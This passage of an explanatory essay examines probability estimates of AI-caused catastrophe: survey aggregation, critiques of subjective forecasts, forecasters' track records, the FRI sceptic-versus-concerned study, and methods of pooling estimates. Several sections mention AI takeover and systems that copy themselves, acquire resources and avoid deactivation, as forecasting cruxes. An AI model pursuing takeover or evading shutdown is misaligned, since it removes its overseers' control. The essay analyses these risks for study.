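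The random mixing also caused a problem. If one person gives 10 percent to all six steps and another gives 99 percent, their own estimates of catastrophe are one in a million and 94 percent, with a mean of 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6 percent, because most combinations include several low numbers. The mixed answers describe imaginary people who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, but real people may tend to be one or the other throughout.

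When a reader raised this, the economist multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead. The mean rose from 9.6 to 17.3 percent, and the geometric figure from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. The result also depended on a few extreme answers. Without the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric figure was about 7 percent.

So the headline figure isn't a good reason to think the risk is 1.6 percent. The more modest claim, that a mean of 10 percent or more is compatible with a better than even chance that the risk is very low, doesn't depend on the mixing. But the "worlds" in this survey come from disagreements among 42 people on the internet, so the 50 percent share of low-risk worlds measures only their opinions.

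### What the steps are good for

Splitting the question into premises hasn't brought people's answers closer together. It also still requires guesswork, because Carlsmith's 40 percent for the fifth premise is as much a personal judgement as a direct estimate of doom would be. There is no particular reason to expect the product of six such judgements to be more accurate than one careful guess.

The steps are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. If Soares and Carlsmith had given only their totals, 77 and 5 percent, a reader might have assumed they disagreed about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In the economist's survey, the 14 of 42 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave higher estimates of the risk than the others. Almost all of the difference came from one question, whether an AI that was trying to take over would succeed. This group put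 the chance at about three in four, and the others put it at about one in two.

Smaller claims are also easier to check against evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) breaks the argument into claims close to Carlsmith's premises, including one that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim on existing systems, and they can use the pace of recent progress to estimate when APS systems will be possible. Data on whether humanity could regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster is much harder to find, and Soares and Carlsmith disagree more about people's ability to stop such systems than about any other part of the argument.

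## Does the record of past forecasts justify trust in these numbers?

Carlsmith's probabilities, the XPT medians and Hubinger's estimate are all personal judgements. We usually trust someone's judgement because they have been right before or can explain how they reached it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that neither reason applies to people who forecast human extinction from AI.

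They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they object to governments using such forecasts but not to academics or companies doing so. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that an expert's unexplained "10 percent" doesn't meet that standard.

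### The case against the numbers

A forecaster could try to justify a probability from similar past cases, as car insurers do with accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20 percent, which the insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed several comparable cases, including the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the questions forecasters are most unsure about.

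Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory, which works fairly well for asteroids. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how companies and governments will handle a new technology. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need, but these comparisons are much less reliable than the physics of asteroids and don't address whether people could control such an AI.

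That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that XPT participants gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet so that computers run faster. They also point out that the tournament's estimates varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to tell from zero on the report's graph.

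Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high p(doom) can also be a way to show commitment. They mention that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a good rule for making laws, but a list of biases in only one direction can't establish whether the estimates are too high on balance.

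Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to ignore surveys that only pool researchers' numbers and to reject restrictions on AI development. They recommend that governments instead choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and that they get better at responding to new evidence. They still see a use for forecasts of things like benchmark scores, changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, where forecasters can build up a record.

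### Does policy need a number anyway?

Refusing to estimate a risk doesn't make it zero. A government that lets companies train ever more capable systems accepts whatever risk comes with them, and a government that stops the companies gives up whatever benefits the systems would have brought. Allowing the training is sensible only if the risk is below some level, and stopping it is sensible only if the risk is above that level, even if the government never states what the level is.

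Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about the size of the risk when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can make reliable forecasts. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do so if it is high. The second condition is harder to meet. For example, a voluntary scheme for reporting accidents would be worth having if the risk were negligible, but might be far too little if the chance of extinction were 10 percent.

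*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who is repeatedly right about AI progress. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) is harsher and attributes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief. This seems unfair, because they dispute whether Hubinger's credence of more than 10 percent gives a government enough reason to act, not whether he can hold it.

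Another reader of the essay objected that policymakers need to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, which they could not learn from an accurate probability alone. With asteroids, one can calculate the risk if nobody acts and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. With AI, it is unclear what "nobody acts" would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster can still compare two policies if someone describes both in enough detail, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

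### What forecasters got wrong about AI

The XPT included 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI benchmarks or competitions. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text. The remaining question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which systems managed in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

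| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 0.003 percent chance that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about a 0.2 percent chance. But the same advances in language models probably caused all four. If a single cause determined them all, the chance implied by the superforecasters' figures could be as high as 2.3 percent. The four outcomes are therefore closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

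The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did much better than educated members of the public but didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts.

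Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction or other long-term risks, so it doesn't favor either people who fear AI or people who don't. This isn't a strong test, though, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone who foresaw the olympiad result could have lost that advantage by doing badly on hydrogen.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in a contest before the XPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised forecasts of progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that professional superforecasters missed by the widest margins and kept guessing too low the next year, while machine learning researchers improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts did even worse than the forecasters. Because these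 accounts conflict, it's hard to use this contest to decide which group to trust.

More recent results are mixed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a survey was nearly exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 percent, against an actual 40.7), and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable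 progress had been about 65 percent as fast as their scenario predicted, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

LEAP has much less of a record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* dates its first survey to the summer of 2025. The institute itself called the panel's median benchmark forecasts low in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A quarter of the superforecasters, though, expect AI to solve at least 60 percent of a set of hard programming problems by 2030.

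One LEAP forecast nearly came true within days. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median panellist gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models had already been released, but a reader who remembers only the gist of the question might well count it.

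### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction. That risk depends both on how capable AI becomes and on how dangerous it would be at that level, and the olympiad result is mostly evidence about capability. A system that can prove theorems might be easy to control, or might help researchers find flaws in other systems.

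LEAP's conditional forecasts, 2 percent for a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, give a rough idea of how much an error about progress could matter. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance had an overall estimate of 3.6 percent. If the surprises lead her to raise that chance to 60 percent, her estimate becomes:

0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 2 = 6.8 percent

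The surprises nearly double her estimate of the risk. But even if she became certain of rapid progress, her estimate would rise only to 10 percent. To go higher, she would have to think such systems were more dangerous than she does now. Similarly, the XPT superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk stayed low even when they had to assume that AGI would arrive.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

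Most of the evidence for forecasting skill covers much shorter periods than those that matter here. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters did events 60 days away. That is a big advantage, but 2100 is more than 70 years away. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to unusual ones.

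Old predictions do little to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is an exception, because it gives a number and a date.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) draws on better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to set off a nuclear test explosion and then declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. By 2022 he could score all the answers. The researchers chose countries where change was plausible but uncommon. Over 25 years, the change in question happened in 12 percent of the nuclear cases and 23 percent of the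 border cases.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did well, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters (lower is better). They also beat a formula that used the actual rate at which countries went nuclear. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well each group separated the countries that went nuclear from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.98 over 5 years and 0.97 over 25, while the others scored 0.93 and 0.89. On average, specialists gave Pakistan a 71 percent chance of going nuclear within 25 years, North Korea 72 percent and Taiwan 1 percent. They also gave Iran 52 percent, but it had not become a declared nuclear power by 2022.

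On borders, expertise made no clear difference, and both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75 as the forecast period lengthened. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that nuclear proliferation has fairly regular causes, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. If he is right, the value of expertise in forecasting AI catastrophe depends mainly on whether such a catastrophe has regular causes that specialists understand, and there are no past cases to learn this from.

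Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round very small chances down to zero, so 65 percent of the answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone could tell a 1 percent risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

The question closest to AI extinction was about nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. The lower of LeCun's and Hubinger's figures will likewise look better as long as the disaster hasn't happened.

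### How many forecasts would it take?

Suppose a forecaster says "1 percent" about 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. Her record looks excellent, but it would have looked the same if the true chances had been much lower:

| True chance of each event | Chance that none of the 300 happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in a million | 99.97% |

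If none of 300 forecast events happened, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was no more than about 1 percent. In general, if none of n events happens, the upper limit is about 3/n, so it would take about three million events to show that a rate is below one in a million. This rule assumes that the events are unrelated. Three hundred forecasts about wars in the same peaceful decade are much weaker evidence because their outcomes are related.

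A forecast of 10 percent would be easier to check. If a forecaster gave 29 unrelated events a 10 percent chance each and none of them happened, the forecasts were probably too high. But to check Hubinger's estimate this way, we would need 29 cases similar to extinction caused by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The other would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95 percent chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimates of rare events can't be detected.

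This result depends on the contest's design. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only 1 question in 100 has a true probability below 1 percent, so luck on the other 99 hides the difference between the forecasters. With the logarithmic score, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and roughly 1,000 if those questions were all about events with a true probability below 1 percent. The argument is a good reason not to rely on ordinary tournaments, but someone could test forecasters on a large set of rare events. We would still have to assume that a person who judges the risk of earthquakes and bank failures well also judges the risk from AI well.

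They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high answers, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Under this score, a forecaster who finds one in a million and 2 percent equally plausible does best by reporting about 1 percent. That is the average of the two, and therefore her credence, though it may look inflated.

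### Choosing the past cases

Anyone who still wants to start from past frequencies has to choose a reference class, and that choice can determine almost the whole answer. Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to turn a record into a probability. If something has happened in k of n similar cases, the rule puts the probability that it happens in the next case at (k + 1) / (n + 2). The counts below are only illustrative.

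| Past cases | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 predictions of the end of the world | none came true | 0.5% |
| 30 technologies that changed the world | none ended humanity | 3% |
| 2 technologies that might kill much of humanity (nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens) | neither has | 25% |
| 5 other human species that lived at the same time as ours | all died out | 86% |

One reason Shendruk gives for doubt is that religions have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This is a fair warning against trusting confident prophets, but most of those predictions didn't come from people who were building the thing they feared. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count a prediction that had come true.

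New technologies seem a more natural comparison. Their safety record is good if the class includes steam engines and telephones, but there is hardly any record if it includes only technologies that could plausibly kill billions. Past technologies are more useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported on the first ESPAI survey, noted that long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular. That regularity helps predict when a system will reach some level of skill, but not whether people will be able to control it.

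The extinction of other human species suggests a very high risk, although researchers still debate how far our ancestors caused it. The comparison applies only if someone builds AI far more capable than people, so 86 percent would be a conditional probability. Neanderthals also didn't design their successors or decide when to release them. A broader class that included every species humans have encountered would give a lower figure, because most of those species still exist. Chimpanzees, for instance, survive but have no say in whether people cut down their forests. Displaced species therefore support a high probability of severe disempowerment more than a high probability of extinction.

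### Uses for a number that nobody can check

This evidence doesn't show whether 10 percent is accurate. Someone might still prefer it to no number, depending on what people would use instead. Vague words can mislead, as President Kennedy's advisers misled him with "a fair chance". Numbers can also mislead, as when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of hers. But her number at least made the disagreement visible, whereas two people who both call the risk "small" may never discover that they disagree.

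A probability is less useful if readers mistake it for a measurement. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* says that the long-range forecasts in one tournament read more like opinion polls than predictions. An opinion poll can still be informative if it comes with the respondents' reasons. The XPT published its forecasters' reasons at length, whereas a one-line post on social media doesn't have room for them.

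Estimates can also contain information about relative risk even if they are all far too high or too low. The college graduates' answers changed enormously with the format, but AI's share of the total extinction risk hardly did. The XPT superforecasters, who gave low probabilities to everything, still ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. Such rankings could still be distorted if forecasters share a bias that inflates fears of AI more than fears of war. A government can use a ranking to help divide a fixed budget among several dangers, but not to determine how large the budget should be or whether the danger from AI is great enough to justify stopping its development.

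## Why do informed people differ so widely, and how should their estimates be combined?

Critics of the XPT suspected that superforecasters and experts still disagreed at the end because they had hardly talked to each other. In April and May 2023, FRI gave 22 people more opportunity to talk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 11 sceptics began with a median probability of 0.10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the 11 concerned participants began with a median of 25 percent. Eight weeks later the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent.

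### Eight weeks of argument

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how common either view is. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to answer above 10 percent. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

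The forecasts covered extinction and a collapse in which the world has fewer than a million people, or an economy of less than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They left out severe disempowerment that involves neither. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't count as one.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned outside experts in three sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. By the end, each group could describe the other's main arguments much as the other group did, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main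 cause of the gap.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk that spring, so even the small convergence didn't come entirely from the discussion.

Adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views work on a question together, often leave the participants unpersuaded. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars usually had new data to argue about, whereas FRI's participants could not get data about 2100.

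The two groups' median probabilities for the death of over 60 percent of humanity within five years were also far apart, at 32 percent and 1 percent, so their disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### Questions that could change minds

FRI asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. It wanted questions that could be answered by 2030, and together they came up with about 250 ideas. The most promising one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

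The table shows the answers of two participants, whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

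If we combine their views on what the testers will find into a single probability of 22 percent, the gap we should expect after the result is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The result would therefore reduce their disagreement by only about 5 percent on average. The gap would widen if the testers found the abilities. If they didn't, Yael would become less worried and the gap would shrink.

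None of the short-term questions explained most of the gap. FRI didn't ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once, so a combination might matter more. But sceptics with very low estimates can't expect to move far. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent or higher, because her possible future estimates, weighted by their probability, have to average 0.1 percent.

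Some popular topics mattered little. The median participant in each group wouldn't change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4 percent a year until 2030. The groups disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070 (median probabilities of 43 and 2 percent), but ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some would take it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

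For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates, but that news would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

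People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. FRI asked the concerned group to imagine that AI systems had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median estimate of catastrophe under that assumption was 37 percent when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour.

### The next thousand years

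The groups agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. But FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, and the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. This is the study's closest question to severe disempowerment, though some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

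FRI also asked about a broader set of harms from AI, including human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these harms | Concerned group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

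These are medians of separate answers, which is why the sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 percent. The two groups' thousand-year estimates were close mainly because the sceptics expected the harm to come later. They still disagreed about extinction this century. The sceptics' median probability that an AI would intentionally cause it by 2100 was 0.02 percent, and the other group's was 12 percent.

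Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the difference between sceptical and concerned participants to disagreements that go beyond AI. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived. Sceptics thought humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed in the same way about whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe or those of the steps to safety.

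### Is it ignorance or self-selection?

People who fear AI often suspect that anyone with a low estimate hasn't studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 replies. He asked how far they agreed with various statements but didn't ask for probabilities.

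The answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might become uncontrollable and would develop a drive to preserve itself. The division was only partial, since 43 percent of respondents thought people overstate the catastrophic risks but 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

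Many respondents didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it at least fairly well. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Respondents who knew about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI (15 percent, compared with 41 percent of the others).

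Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but I think the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared). Much of that correlation could come from safety researchers, about 9 percent of the sample, who knew the terms and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried.

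Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the readings clearly changed their views, though people learn much less from reading for under five minutes than from studying the subject.

FRI's sceptics are better evidence against the ignorance explanation, because they spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain the other side's case and still hardly changed their estimates. But FRI chose people who had already taken part in the XPT and finished it with low estimates. Ignorance can't explain their estimates, though it may explain those of AI researchers who have never looked into the question.

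Sceptics, in turn, suspect that people with high estimates chose to work on AI risk because they were already worried. Such self-selection probably explains part of the gap between the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5 or 10 percent and the 25 percent median both in FRI's concerned group and at the Summit on Existential Security. It doesn't explain the 5 percent, since ESPAI respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

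Self-selection also doesn't show that the worried people are wrong. An engineer who found a crack in a bridge and a nervous driver who has never inspected one may both join a campaign to close it, so the campaigners' unusual worry doesn't show whether the bridge is cracked. One could learn more by paying randomly chosen AI researchers to study both sides for 80 hours and comparing their estimates with those of colleagues who hadn't. Field's readings were randomized but very short, and FRI's long project wasn't randomized.

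### Five estimates and three averages

Someone who can't settle the disagreement may still want a single number. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 10, 25 and 50 percent. There are three common ways to combine their answers:

- The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 1 + 10 + 25 + 50) / 5, or about 17 percent.
- The median is 10 percent.
- The geometric mean of odds is about 5 percent. The odds against catastrophe are 999, 99, 9, 3 and 1 to 1. Multiplying these five numbers gives 2,670,327, whose fifth root is 19.3. The combined odds are therefore 1 to 19.3, or 1 chance in 20.3.

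The mean is right if you think that one of the five people has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. The mean is then your own credence, so you can use it to bet. A few high answers can dominate it, but on this assumption they should, because the person who said 50 percent has a one in five chance of being right.

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are. This is useful if you suspect some people answered carelessly, but it loses information if they meant what they said.

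The geometric mean of odds is suitable when everyone is estimating the same thing and their errors multiply the odds. If one person's odds are ten times too high and another's are ten times too low, the errors cancel. Also, if everyone learns of an event that doubles their odds of catastrophe, the combined odds double too. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities has this second property only if you also give more weight to the people who had expected the event.

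All three methods can go wrong when people have different evidence. Suppose three people start at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Each discovers a separate fact that doubles the odds, so each now says 18 percent. All three methods would combine these estimates into 18 percent, but someone who knew all three facts would have odds of 8 to 9, or 47 percent. If they had all discovered the same fact, 18 percent would be correct.

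The next table shows how the results react to zeros and to copied opinions.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original five | 17.2% | 10% | 4.9% |
| The lowest becomes one in a billion | 17.2% | 10% | 0.3% |
| The lowest becomes zero | 17.2% | 10% | 0% |
| Three more people say 50% | 29.5% | 37.5% | 13.6% |

With the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero, however many other people answer. A single answer of 100 percent makes it 100 percent, and if the group includes both, the result is undefined. Analysts often replace zeros with a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number they choose. Real answers can also be very close to zero, as when one of FRI's sceptics answered one in a billion.

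If the three new people in the last row simply read the same essay as the person who first said 50 percent, they add no evidence, but all three averages still rise and the median almost quadruples. It would be better to count the four of them as one. FRI's concerned participants may have learned from the same few writers, so their 11 estimates, like those of the 241 language models, could provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent estimates.

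Another option is to leave the estimates uncombined. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and recommends reporting two numbers. For a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides you can't see, the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because four sides could have one. The gap between the two numbers shows how much is unknown, but someone still has to decide which possibilities count as plausible, which is much harder for AI than for a die.

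### Splitting the difference

Philosophers have studied how two people should react when they discover that they disagree. In an example from David Christensen, you and a friend each work out in your heads everyone's equal share of a restaurant bill. You are equally good at arithmetic, but you get $43 and she gets $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in your answer, and about as confident in hers as in your own, since you have no reason to think the mistake was hers.

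Adam Elga defends a general version of this idea, the equal weight view. Before the meal, you would have said that you and your friend were equally likely to be right if you disagreed. Elga thinks the disagreement alone shouldn't change that. Otherwise you could become convinced that you are better at arithmetic than your friend just by noticing how often she disagrees with you.

Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. He thinks that if you reasoned correctly from it and your friend didn't, you may not have to change your estimate as much as she does. This seems right but is hard to apply, because both sides in FRI's project thought they had reasoned well.

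The equal weight view doesn't specify which average to use. For FRI's final medians of 20 and 0.12 percent, the arithmetic mean is 10 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 percent. A headline of "10 percent" based on the arithmetic mean would not describe the typical opinion in either group.

It is also unclear who counts as a peer. Christensen adds that you needn't give your friend's answer equal weight if she says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. An estimate of 99.99 percent may look just as absurd to LeCun, and 0.01 percent may look just as absurd to Yampolskiy, but they have no equivalent of the restaurant bill to check. Christensen wants people to judge each other's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the disputed reasoning, but the participants in FRI's project also disagreed about what counts as good reasoning.

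Elga accepts that his view has less force in such cases. People who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many related moral questions too. Each can therefore think, before considering abortion itself, that the other has poor judgement on such matters and need not be treated as a peer. The same is true of someone who trusts theoretical arguments about AI and someone who thinks such arguments usually fail.

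Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with identical probabilities can't disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this theorem but notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful. FRI's two groups clearly didn't start with identical probabilities, and they also didn't trust each other's reasoning enough to update much on it.

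### Whom should an outsider trust?

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do when expert estimates in one chart run from 0.1 to 100 percent, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests things a novice can check when experts disagree, including their arguments, credentials, track records and interests, and how many other experts agree with them.

Most of these checks provide little guidance on AI risk. Counting the experts who agree can mislead, because many of them may rely on the same sources. Judging credentials requires deciding who counts as an expert, and a list of people who build AI systems would look very different from a list of those who study how such systems might go wrong. Track records don't settle whose estimates to trust, since superforecasters and domain experts have done about equally well on the XPT's short-term questions.

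Staff at AI companies could have incentives to give either low or high estimates. They may prefer a low estimate because government restrictions on AI could reduce the value of their pay and shares, and because it is unpleasant to believe that their own work could kill people. But warning that a product is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, which may attract investors, and strict rules could hurt smaller competitors more. A safety team may also get more money and influence if its colleagues take the danger seriously. Nobody has measured the net effect of these incentives, so outsiders have no good reason to adjust every AI company estimate up or down by a fixed amount. Resigning in protest, as Coxon did, is good evidence that an employee is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

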